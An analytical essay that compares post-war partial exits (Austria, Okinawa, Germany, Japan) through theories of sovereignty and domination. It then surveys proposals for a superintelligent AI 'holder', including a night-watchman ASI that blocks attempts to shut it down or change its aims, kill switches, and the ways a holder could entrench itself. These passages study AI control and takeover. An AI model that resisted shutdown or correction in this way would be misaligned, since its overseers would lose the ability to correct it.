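The Four Powers also occupied Austria after the war, but kept no bases there and no right to return. They signed a treaty restoring its independence on 15 May 1955, ten days after West Germany became sovereign, and their troops were gone by late October.

Austria gave up its freedom to choose allies in exchange for the troops' withdrawal. It had promised Moscow that spring to become permanently neutral, and its parliament wrote neutrality into constitutional law the day after the deadline for the troops to leave. It also bought back oilfields and factories that the Soviet authorities had taken as German property. West Germany could not have made the same bargain without giving up NATO, which Adenauer did not want to do.

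Even so, Articles 12 to 16 of the treaty still restricted Austria's armed forces and weapons, in terms its drafters borrowed from the 1947 peace treaties with Italy and other former enemies. Austria removed these limits without negotiating a new treaty. On 6 November 1990 it told the four signatories that it considered the articles obsolete, partly because the German settlement showed that the four no longer thought such controls necessary. It kept the ban on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Soviet Union replied the same day that it had no objection, and the United States and France agreed within a week.

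A country that no longer has foreign troops on its soil can set aside an old restriction fairly easily, because the holder would have to make an effort to enforce it. By 1990 nobody had a reason to do so.

### Okinawa since the return

Okinawa had the opposite problem, since the foreign legal power ended but the troops stayed. The land the American military occupies there has shrunk by roughly a third, from about 28,000 hectares in 1972 to some 18,000 today. The prefecture makes up about 0.6 percent of the country. But Okinawa Prefecture's *A Message from Okinawa* (2026) shows that its share of the land in Japan that only American forces use rose from 58.7 percent in May 1972 to 70.3 percent in January 2026. These figures imply that the bases on the mainland shrank by around 60 percent over the same period.

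The power to keep the land passed from the American administration to the Japanese government. In December 1971 the Diet passed a law that let the government keep using land for the bases for up to five years without the owners' consent. Later laws served the same purpose. When Governor Masahide Ota refused in 1995 to sign documents that would force unwilling owners to lease their plots, the prime minister took him to court and won. Okinawans can now vote for the government that makes these decisions, but they are just over 1 percent of Japan's population.

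The prefecture counts 946 accidents involving American military aircraft between the return and the end of 2025. Most were emergency landings, and 49 were crashes. Over the same period it counts 6,409 crimes by American personnel and others covered by the status of forces agreement, including 600 serious ones such as murder, robbery and rape. The totals don't show whether Americans offend more often than residents, but residents would not have suffered these crimes without the bases. Officials have also asked to inspect bases they suspect of polluting rivers and springs with chemicals, but the prefecture reports they got no access.

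The best-known dispute is about the Marine Corps air station at Futenma, which takes up a quarter of the city of Ginowan. After three American servicemen raped a schoolgirl in 1995, the two governments agreed the next year to close the station. They planned to replace it with a base now under construction at Henoko, on a quieter part of the same island. In a 2019 referendum, 72 percent of voters opposed filling in the sea there. When the prefecture refused to approve a change to the works, the Japanese government went to court and approved it in the governor's place in December 2023. Using a Japanese court was a legal improvement on the High Commissioner's earlier practice of overruling elected Okinawans on his own authority, but the base's opponents got much the same result.

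On 13 September 2026, Okinawans elected Genta Koja as governor over Denny Tamaki, who had opposed the Henoko plan for eight years. Koja is the first governor in 12 years to support the plan, according to Japan Today's *Okinawa gets 1st governor in 12 years backing U.S. base relocation plan* (2026). Exit polls found that about half the voters cared most about the economy and 21 percent about the bases. More than half approved of the relocation. It is hard to tell how much of that approval was support and how much was resignation, because Okinawa had almost no means left to stop the project.

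The new governor moved closer to Tokyo on another issue on 16 October, when he accepted the deployment of the Osprey, an American tilt-rotor transport aircraft, at Futenma. Previous governors had opposed it since before it arrived in 2012, and residents worry about accidents and noise. Koja said that demanding its withdrawal was "not realistic", since it had been there for more than ten years and Japan's forces also flew it (Xinhua's *Governor of Japan's Okinawa accepts U.S. Osprey deployment, reverses longtime stance* (2026) quotes him from Japanese reports).

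By then a killing had made the status of forces agreement a central issue in Okinawan politics again. In early October police arrested a 20-year-old Marine on suspicion of robbing and murdering a local woman at a hotel. On 9 October the prefectural assembly called for a fundamental review of the agreement, according to the state-run China Military's *Okinawa assembly calls for review of Japan-US SOFA after murder case* (2026), which cited Kyodo News. Prosecutors indicted the Marine later that month. On 9 November Koja said he too would call for a "fundamental review", according to CBS News' *Okinawa governor calls for review of U.S.-Japan troops pact*.

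Koja wants the Americans to hand over suspects promptly when Japan asks for them before an indictment, and wants Japanese laws, including aviation law, to apply to American forces. EconoTimes' *Okinawa Governor Seeks Review of U.S. Forces Pact After Alleged Killing* (2026) adds that he is pressing for the faster return of some base land under a 2013 agreement. The Serbian broadcaster RTS's *Окинава не жели више да чека* reported on 7 November that he had asked for quick action on another old agreement, under which 9,000 American troops would leave the island.

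Koja's acceptance of the Osprey is consistent with his request for a new agreement. He accepts that the bases will stay and wants Japanese law to govern what happens around them. Okinawan leaders were considering something similar in 1962. Because he accepts the bases, his requests are harder for Tokyo to dismiss than those of a governor who wanted the Marines gone.

But Koja cannot start a review himself. The 1960 agreement lets either national government ask for a revision at any time, but its text has never changed. Germany got its rules revised within three years of unification, so an alliance with the United States does not make revision impossible. On 6 November 2026 Japan and the United States announced joint steps to reduce crimes by American troops and further talks about local communities and Japan's legal system, but no change to the agreement.

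Koja has had some success with Tokyo on a smaller matter. On 22 November Minoru Kihara, the chief government spokesman, told him that the government hoped to reconvene a council on the burdens of Futenma by the end of the year, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Hold Council on Futenma Base Issues by Year-End* (2026). The council had not met since April 2019. Koja has also asked for a date when Ginowan will get its land back. The relocation will take until at least 2036, forty years after the two governments agreed to close the station.

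## Judging whether the host country is free

When an occupier leaves but keeps bases or reserved rights, the same treaties can make the host country look independent by one standard and still occupied by another. Scholars have asked who holds authority in law and in practice, how far the stronger state restrains itself, whether the weaker one consents, and whether anyone keeps a power over the host that the host cannot check.

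### Legal authority and practical control

In *Sovereignty* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner separates four meanings of the word:

- International legal sovereignty: other states recognise the country as legally independent.
- Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648: the country keeps outside authorities from governing anything on its territory.
- Domestic sovereignty: the government controls what happens inside its borders.
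- Interdependence sovereignty: the government controls what crosses them.

A country can have some of these without the others. In 1952 Japan had wide recognition and an effective government, but only American courts could try American soldiers there. West Germany had an effective government years before the Three Powers recognised its full authority. *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* notes that many universally recognised states cannot govern effectively.

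According to Krasner, rulers have usually honoured legal recognition but have treated the right to keep outsiders out (Westphalian sovereignty) as provisional. He calls this organised hypocrisy, because rulers keep affirming a norm while acting against it. Power among states is so unequal, he argues, that the strong can often coerce the weak or impose terms on them. Weak rulers also invite outsiders in when it suits them. In his scheme, an invitation leaves legal sovereignty intact but can still compromise Westphalian sovereignty. This describes the case of Adenauer's government well, since it helped the Allies open West German mail.

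Krasner's categories discourage comparing West Germany with an imaginary state that no outsider ever interfered with. But if outsiders have compromised the sovereignty of nearly every state at some time, showing that they compromised West Germany's does not settle whether the arrangement was tolerable. Similarly, the categories describe Japan's residual sovereignty over Okinawa exactly but do not explain what was wrong with that arrangement.

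### Restraint by the stronger state

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed the great wars, from 1815 to the end of the Cold War. A victor can use its temporary advantage to dominate the losers, or it can practice what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, accepting limits on its power in return for their cooperation. Weaker states need some reason to trust that restraint, and he thinks the United States gave them two. Its open political system let allies watch and argue about its decisions, and institutions such as NATO tied it to procedures it could not easily abandon.

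Many scholars expected the alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* attributes their survival to binding institutions. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the account of restraint but doubts that the institutions limit a dominant state.

The record of the bases offers some support for each view. The United States kept its promise to offer Japan the NATO rules on criminal jurisdiction, and in 2025 Congress made large troop cuts in Europe conditional on consulting allies. But the Americans never formally used the prior consultation procedure they shared with Japan. The openness of American politics also helped Americans first, including the senators who forced Japan's choice between the two Chinese governments. It did little about what Washington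 hid, such as the CIA's payments to Japanese candidates.

Okinawa favours Schweller, because the United States avoided the binding institution available there, a UN trusteeship.

A record of restraint also takes years to build and may not outlast a change of government. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The war is awkward for his argument because the United States invaded in 2003 over the objections of France and Germany, both NATO allies.

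### Hierarchy by consent

David Lake, another political scientist, thinks one state can have real authority over another without any law granting it. In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), he describes this authority as an exchange between a dominant state and the citizens of a subordinate one. The dominant state supplies order and protection, and the citizens accept its right to direct some of their affairs. The arrangement lasts as long as both sides prefer it to the alternatives.

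On this view, a country can hand over its sovereignty in parts. Wikisum's *Hierarchy in International Relations* gives Lake's scale for security, which runs from an ordinary alliance to a sphere of influence, a neutralised state, a weak protectorate and finally a full protectorate. Japan's promise in 1951 not to offer bases to third powers resembles a sphere of influence, and Austria after 1955 was a neutralised state. Okinawa went beyond a full protectorate because the United States governed it directly.

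In *Hierarchy in International Relations*, Lake (2009) measures security hierarchy by the dominant state's military presence in a country and by the number of allies the country has that the dominant state does not share. More bases and fewer independent allies mean more hierarchy. Japan and West Germany in the 1950s were very subordinate by both measures, since both had many American bases and neither had an ally outside the American network.

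The measure leaves out most of what the negotiators disputed. The end of Four Power rights in 1991 did not by itself change either indicator for Germany. If the count goes by which country governs the territory, the return of Okinawa in 1972 could even make Japan look less free, because the bases there would then count as being in Japan.

In a separate statistical study, Lake found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence, and concluded that they benefit from subordination. Yoshida would probably have agreed. But by keeping its spending low, Japan was also refusing Dulles, who had pressed hard for rearmament. Low defence spending could therefore mean either that Japan was receiving protection in return for obedience or that it was successfully disobeying.

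The larger difficulty is deciding whose consent counts, since the Diet that approved the peace treaty had no Okinawan members. An exchange with "the citizens" of a country can be good for most of them because a few bear the burden.

### The master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts his account of freedom from Roman slavery. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he is still a slave because he needs his master's permission. Pettit's ideal is non-domination, and a person lacks it if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with him, even if nobody ever uses that power.

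In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says an agent interferes with a person by removing one of their options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving them about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone if it can interfere more or less at will in the choices that matter for living freely in their society. By his test, people are sufficiently protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

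In Pettit's theory, interference does not dominate people who control it themselves. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and tells the friend to return it only after a day's notice. The friend then restricts the owner, but on the owner's terms. This explains why Adenauer cared so much about where the Allies' rights came from. If West Germany had granted those rights, they would have been more like the friend's hold on the key, a restriction on West Germany's own terms.

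In the Berlin hijacking trial, Judge Stern refused to treat unlimited powers as harmless just because officials were not using them, and Pettit reasons in much the same way.

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the argument to relations between countries and holds that no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. He thinks only a state that represents its people can claim this freedom for them. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, replies that whoever dominates any state, representative or not, also dominates its people's power to decide how they are governed.

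The example of East Germany supports her argument. Its government did not represent its people, but the Soviet army's right to intervene still harmed them, because it made replacing that government seem hopeless. East Germans did replace it in 1989, when the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

By Pettit's standard, Allied restraint is not enough, because Brandt still needed the Three Powers' permission for his treaties with the East.

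### Whether some unchecked power always remains

Simpson thinks nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none strong enough to control him alone, though any two could do it together. The slave still depends on their goodwill, because two of them could change their minds. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, since others could always combine against them.

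A state can protect people from such combinations, but it can also abuse its power, and Pettit relies on the people as a whole to resist that abuse. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to crush any individual. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's self-restraint, but Pettit's theory does not accept self-restraint as a check.

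Niko Kolodny makes a related objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and he also thinks Pettit has misidentified the problem. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the worry about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about protection from invasion and about social hierarchy. He adds that only individual human beings can be one another's inferiors. On that view, Japan could not be inferior to the United States, but an Okinawan farmer could be inferior to the officer who took his land.

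One of Kolodny's examples is a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people. Even if both penalties deter equally well, the law marks black people as worth less. Okinawan courts could not try American soldiers for crimes against Okinawans, and this may have caused so much anger because it likewise marked Okinawans as worth less. A list of who can interfere with whom would miss that part of the grievance.

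Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* by asking what a group needs before it has any power. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park near her home. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough to overpower her together, but two who wanted to could do it as a team only if each knew of the other's wish and they had some plan for acting on it. Lovett and Pettit contrast the neighbours with white customers in a café in the segregated American South. Those customers dominate a black customer even if they say nothing, because they all know that the others will back anyone who orders him out.

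Pettit has since argued more precisely that a person is dominated only if an agent that already exists could interfere with them. The possibility that such an agent will come to exist is not enough. He also argues that citizens can check a government without being able to persecute individuals, because they have ready plans for voting, suing and protesting but not for persecuting anyone. Similarly, drivers all follow the rules of the road to avoid collisions, but this does not give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

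This is a good answer for life in a reasonably healthy democracy, but it is less convincing for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have reason to fear the masters because they could so easily reach an understanding, yet maintain that he is not dominated until the masters are able to act together. The slave would be unlikely to see a difference between masters who can already act together and masters who could easily agree to.

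The answer does not help an occupier. The Three Powers in Germany and the American forces on Okinawa were already organised, knew their own strength and could make plans, so they were able to interfere in exactly Pettit's sense. A treaty could remove their legal permission and make using force politically harder, but it could not remove their ability to use it.

Simpson discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Simpson notes that people can still be free of such a giant if their state is strong enough to protect them from him. Japan and West Germany had no such protection from the United States, the giant in their case, and they depended on it to protect them from the Soviet Union.

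The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees, and Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible, so the useful question is how much protection a host has. Pettit also distinguishes deferring to someone who can interfere from deferring to someone whose patronage one wants. The emergency power in the 1952 treaty was a power to interfere, while Trump's 2026 threat to remove troops from Germany was closer to a threat to withdraw patronage.

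### Five questions about a settlement

These theories suggest five questions that an outsider can put to almost any partial exit:

- Who can start the use of the power? If the holder can act on its own judgment, the host depends on its goodwill, however good its record.
- Who can end the arrangement? Consent that later governments cannot withdraw soon stops being evidence of what the host wants. Pettit treats a state's power to keep people in against their will as a form of domination, and an alliance without an exit is similar.
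- Are the terms public? Ikenberry's argument depends on openness. By Lovett and Pettit's reasoning, citizens can resist together only if they all know what there is to resist, so a secret agreement removes one of the checks on itself.
- Can a court review it? A court that can overrule the holder is an external check in a way that the holder's own promises are not.
- Who bears the costs? Kolodny insists that complaints ultimately belong to individuals. Pettit asks whether the people who lose from a decision have good reason to put it down to bad luck under a fair system, and not to hostility or indifference towards them.

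| Settlement | Who could start | Who could end | Public terms | Court review | Who bore the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1955 | The Allies, with Bonn's agreement for troop security | Bonn, for troop security, by passing a law; no agreed end for the other rights | The treaty, but not the surveillance | None for the reserved rights | People under surveillance, and Berliners with nobody to sue |
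| Japan, 1952 | The United States, except against riots | Both governments together, though the Americans could leave | The treaty, but the Diet voted before seeing the details | Very little, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1959 | Taxpayers and base towns |
| Japan, 1960 | The United States, after consultation in some cases | Either government from 1970, with a year's notice | The treaty, but not the secret exceptions | Very little, under the 1959 ruling | Base towns, and increasingly Okinawa |
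| Okinawa, 1957 | The High Commissioner | The United States | Yes, in a published order | American courts had the last word | Okinawans, especially landowners |
| United Germany, 1991 | No one, under the old Four Power rights; allies used bases with German consent | Germany, with two years' notice to the troops; no end date for the limits in the east | The treaties, but not the old surveillance agreements | German courts, which give the government wide discretion | Taxpayers, who paid for the Soviet withdrawal, and base towns |

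Okinawa does best on publicity and worst on who could start and end the use of power. Eisenhower's order set out the High Commissioner's powers publicly, but those powers were still complete. Court review is weak in every row. United Germany does best overall, but it still had surveillance agreements that its citizens did not know about.

The host's right to end the arrangement probably matters most, because a host that can leave can also bargain over everything else. But Japan has this right and still has not obtained a revised status of forces agreement, so the right gives a host little leverage if the other side is confident that the host will not use it.

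### Where the standards disagree

The theories disagree most clearly about Japan after 1960. An elected parliament had approved the treaty, Japan could leave after ten years, and its voters kept returning governments that wanted the alliance. For Lake that is a working bargain, and Ikenberry could point to a superpower that had accepted new limits. Japan fares worse by Pettit's standard because it had little control over individual uses of the bases. Tokyo could object only if Washington asked, and Washington had secretly arranged not to ask about the most sensitive cases. Pettit's standard is the better guide here, because voters could hardly have consented to exceptions that their ministers denied.

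Austria and Japan show that a country with fewer legal limits can be under more foreign control in practice. In 1960 Japan had fewer formal limits on its weapons and alliances than Austria, but it had American bases, while Austria had no foreign bases. A lawyer comparing the two countries' legal texts might call Japan freer, but Austria is clearly freer by Lake's measure of military presence. For a host worried about interference, the absence of foreign troops probably matters more than having fewer legal limits.

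United Germany is another difficult case for Lake's measure, because it still had large American forces and no independent allies but had gained the right to send those forces home. That right made the same bases very different from what they had been in 1955. Krasner's and Pettit's categories both reflect the change.

The hardest disagreement is about who the host is. Okinawa has been an ordinary part of a sovereign democracy since 1972, and Japan as a whole would now pass most of the standards. But Pettit's question about bad luck has a different answer for Okinawans. A voter in Tokyo who loses an argument about the bases can reasonably put the loss down to the ordinary workings of democracy. An Okinawan who has seen the work at Henoko continue despite the referendum has much less reason to call it bad luck, even though the decisions now come from Tokyo.

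## Proposals for an AI holder that keeps the peace without governing

Since 2024 several writers have suggested how an AI holder could prevent wars and the spread of dangerous AI while other countries go on governing themselves. Most of them assume that somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that it will be aligned, meaning that it will do what its makers intend. Adenauer worried in 1951 that an occupier who merely stops using its authority can start again, and the same worry applies to all of these plans.

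### An American lead and an offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a military advantage large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival fired them. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000.

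Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies under American leadership to reach superintelligence first, with a lead of perhaps two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits.

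Under this plan the United States keeps its entire military lead and gives its word. It authorises the arrangement, which has no end date, and nobody else could stop it from changing the terms. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology under a regime "ultimately underwritten by American military power". The comparison makes his plan look better than it is, because the Soviet Union also backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and could have retaliated if Washington had abused its position. Any member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. A country facing an American monopoly on superintelligence would have no counterweight like the Soviet Union, and Aschenbrenner does not mention a right to leave.

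He also rejects a treaty signed before anyone has won, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and each side would be tempted to cheat. But the United States would also be tempted to break its promise after winning, when it would have less to fear from doing so.

### Building the promise into the AI

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants the United States to make a promise it could not break. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026), he advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which could fall far behind if the United States came to produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output.

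Davidson thinks these countries should use their bargaining power while they still have it. They could host data centres, invest in AI companies, and threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States denied them the best AI. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so they could destroy the centres if the United States cut off their access.

If that failed to keep them strong, they would need the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refused to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would keep its wealth and could use the AI for nearly everything else. The AI would restrain its owner but would not have to police anyone. Davidson argues optimistically that Washington would lose very little, since seizing other countries is not an important American goal, and that it would gain their cooperation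 and the safety of its data centres.

Davidson then raises the best objection himself. The promise binds the United States only if it cannot get around the AI by retraining it, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres it runs on. The United States would therefore have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently, which Davidson calls "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off". Other governments could not verify the promise just by inspecting how the AI was trained, because they would also need to know who would win if Americans tried to overpower it. He thinks the handover would realistically be gradual, with no clear point at which humans lose the ability to take back control. Neither the middle powers nor Americans would then know when American control had ended and the middle powers' protection had begun.

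Weaker versions exist. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their suggestions is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. They present this mainly as a signal of American intentions, because a guarantee would face several problems:

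- Users can often get an AI to do things its developers meant it to refuse, and anyone with access to the model's internal parameters can remove its refusals cheaply.
- An AI that respects the rule might help to build a successor that does not.
- It might also do ordinary research that leads to a new weapon, which the United States could then use without the AI.
- Rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no second, secret system.

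Patell and Guest also suggest more speculative ideas. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone. Or it could build weapons with built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace. The chip proposal looks more promising, because the country holding the chips would not need to understand how any AI works. An American government with decisive capability might seize the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host country and its main target at the same time. Patell and Guest accept that no American government is likely to agree to any of this today.

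### The night watchman

The proposal closest to a partial exit comes from Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, takes the name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing towards it, with war possible and the alignment problem more or less solved. Instead of one side winning, they agree to build a single AI with a few duties:

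- It stops countries from invading each other, and prevents genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Ordinary crime stays with national governments.
- It prevents anyone from building a comparable AI, unless it can check that the new one would not do what the watchman exists to prevent. It also keeps improving itself, so that the limit on other AIs can rise.
- It blocks attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance.

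If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone.

The major powers would authorise the watchman by signing a document that sets out its duties. They would then need enough access to its training to confirm that it follows that document and has no hidden loyalty. Changing its duties or retiring it would require their consensus. Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States or China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years. He suggests settling disputes about what the rules mean with a panel of people or AIs, or with instructions that let the watchman work out what such a panel would decide. With the second method, the watchman would interpret the limits on its own power, much as American courts on Okinawa had the last word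 on the limits of American rule.

Neyman's watchman would do much more than keep the peace. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and prevent extortion in negotiations between states. One reader pointed out that nearly all negotiation uses leverage over the other side, so deciding which leverage is unfair would be a political judgement. An AI that made such judgements for every government would, to some extent, be governing.

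The bargain could also exclude people it affects. Neyman accepts that China might join only if the rules let it invade Taiwan, which he would regret but thinks may be necessary. He finds encouragement in the US Constitution, whose drafters compromised over the slave trade. But enslaved people had no part in that compromise, and Taiwan might have no part in this one. Okinawans were in much the same position when Japan and the Allies signed the 1951 peace treaty.

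### Objections to the night watchman

Several readers objected to Neyman's post. One asked what countries would bargain with once war was impossible. Today each side in a negotiation knows that the other could fight. If the watchman rules that out, the result depends on what happens when talks fail. On Earth, everyone might keep what they have, which would favour whoever held disputed land when the watchman started work, such as Russia, which holds the southern Kuriles that Japan claims. Nobody owns anything in space yet, so the drafters would have to choose a rule for it at the start, and a major power might reject any rule that left it worse off than having no watchman. This seems to be the most serious objection, because Neyman wants to postpone the big questions about how to divide the future, and the watchman's rules would answer some of them immediately.

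Another reader thought the proposal was close in spirit to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader considered three ways in which an AI might do better:

- **Commitment.** An AI might make promises more credible. But countries can already make very strong commitments, for example by agreeing to attack whoever breaks a rule, and the reader thought they mostly don't because they do not know what they want to commit to.
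- **Judgement.** An AI might be harder to sway than a human judge. But powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial people, although they could have found some, and it is not obvious that even a perfectly aligned AI would be more impartial.
- **Enforcement.** An AI might use its surveillance only for the agreed purpose. The reader conceded that this could be a big deal.

The last point is the best reply to the comparison with the United States. The Allies' power to open West German mail did not stay limited to protecting their troops. Another commenter suggested that an AI inspector, unlike a human one, could forget everything it saw except evidence of a banned weapon. The answer was that people would distrust such a promise by default, and that someone would be tempted to widen the searches once they were routine.

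Judgement would be a weak point even if enforcement were perfect. One commenter asked what the watchman would do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a state that was committing genocide against it. Rules written in advance are unlikely to settle such cases. Another commenter suspected that any AI trained for this job would pick up other values, so that no government could trust it to be neutral.

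Others objected to the concentration of power itself, and one called a worldwide monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Neyman's post already contains some possible remedies. One AI could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision followed the rules, and a third could act. Or China and the United States could each build a watchman to oversee the other's part of the world, though he admits this does not settle what happens when the two disagree. Separate systems would help only if they did not all fail in the same way.

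A more cautious plan would postpone the handover until researchers knew much more about alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts, then spend roughly ten years on alignment. Around 2040, governments give AI control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, including nuclear weapons, while humans keep the policy layer. A president would still make everyday decisions, but the AI would refuse if ordered to launch the missiles for no reason. Other countries accept observer status, with little real say, in exchange for a share of the benefits. The delay makes misplaced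 trust in the AI less likely but gives those countries no more control.

### A temporary world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the less hopeful premise that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could become an unplanned world government if the AI then improves itself very quickly. The project's board would decide what the AI obeys, and soon nobody outside the project would be strong enough to oppose it.

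Forethought wants governments to run the project, because a company's AI would by default obey the company's chief executive or largest shareholders. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, so that the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by size. The shares would be fixed so that a country couldn't gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They would be weighted because, with one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

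The whole structure would be temporary, and members would agree at the start to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The satellite consortium Intelsat began this way, with interim rules in 1964 that its members later replaced with permanent ones. Forethought proposes this because it thinks people will design a better world government after they have had more time to think, with help from AI.

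Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Forethought thinks such assurances would make these countries less likely to steal the AI or attack the project, but it does not explain what would make the assurances credible. It is also reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, and countries outside the coalition would have no vote in the renegotiation.

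The time limit is the plan's best feature, but it covers only the rules. The project would still have its AI when the rules expired, and would probably be much stronger than when it signed them. A member that liked the interim terms could stall, as the United States did over trusteeship for Okinawa. Forethought offers these features tentatively, saying they become more attractive if an accidental world government is a real possibility.

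### Who could end each arrangement

| Proposal | What the holder keeps | Who authorises it | Who can change it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The American military lead | The United States, with rivals accepting its offer | The United States | No end given |
| Davidson | American wealth and an AI that will not attack other states | The United States, under pressure from middle powers | Nobody, if it works | It is meant to be permanent |
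| Neyman | An AI strong enough to stop any army or rival AI | The major powers, by treaty | The major powers, by consensus | The same consensus retires the AI |
| Forethought | Control of the first AGI and whatever it builds | A coalition of democracies | Its members, by weighted vote | The rules expire after a set period, but the capability does not |

No proposal gives an ordinary country the right to leave, which Japan has had since 1970. The omission is defensible in Neyman's proposal, because a country that could opt out could also build a rival AI or prepare an invasion. But most of the world would then depend on a bargain between a few governments. Davidson's kill switches are a partial exception, since weaker countries could use them without American permission.

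None of the four proposals cites the occupations of Japan or Germany. Davidson's piece mentions Japan only as one of today's middle powers. Elsewhere in the online debate about AI, one writer hopes that the winner of an AI war would let other nations stay sovereign, as Japan was after 1945. The writer makes the comparison in passing and leaves out the seven years of occupation, the bases and Okinawa.

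### Why a holder might entrench itself

Some writers on AI think all such plans are unrealistic, because whoever gets decisive capability will use it to make their position permanent. Patell and Guest show why a promise not to do so is hard to believe. In their model, one state expects to gain decisive capability, and a rival must decide whether to start a war before that happens. The first state is either restrained, and would gain nothing from crushing the rival, or aggressive, and would gain an amount V. It pledges restraint, and would lose an amount m if it broke the pledge.

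The aggressive state keeps its pledge after gaining the capability only if m is at least as large as V. If m is smaller, the state will still make the pledge, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. The rival learns nothing from the pledge, because both kinds of state want to avoid an early war and would make the same one. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help either, since the money is gone whatever the state does later. The two kinds behave differently only if the aggressive one would rather fight early than have the advantage and not use it.

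Decisive capability makes V very large and probably makes m smaller, because the holder needs allies and a good reputation less. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Intentions can also change, through an election or because leaders come to like having so much power. In the 1950s, by contrast, the occupiers needed German and Japanese help, which they could have lost by breaking their word.

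Patell and Guest are more optimistic about the period before anyone has decisive capability. They argue that rivals will be unsure whether it is possible, whether the United States is about to get it and whether Washington would use it against them, so modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. This is reasonable, but reassured rivals are not necessarily safe, because an aggressive holder would also want them to stay calm until it was too late to act.

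Entrenchment could begin in the holder's own country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy and raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with an obedient robot army would never have to fear a coup or an uprising. He admits that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist using it, but hopes that the American constitutional tradition would hold. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the race he recommends would weaken the institutions he relies on.

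A holder might not want to dominate anyone, and Forethought notes that the first AGI project could give its power back, for instance by publishing its models. But even a holder with modest aims has a strong reason to stop others from catching up, since a rival with a better AI could disarm it. Aschenbrenner's and Neyman's plans both include preventing rivals, so a holder could entrench itself by doing what it had promised. The major powers in Neyman's plan could still vote to retire the watchman, but by then they would be relying on it to obey them.

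## Making the same choices for an AI holder

Suppose one government controls an AI several years ahead of anyone else's and could use it to disarm any other country. It has decided not to govern anyone outside its borders, but it still wants a security backstop. It faces the same choices as the occupiers did, from what to keep to when to give it up.

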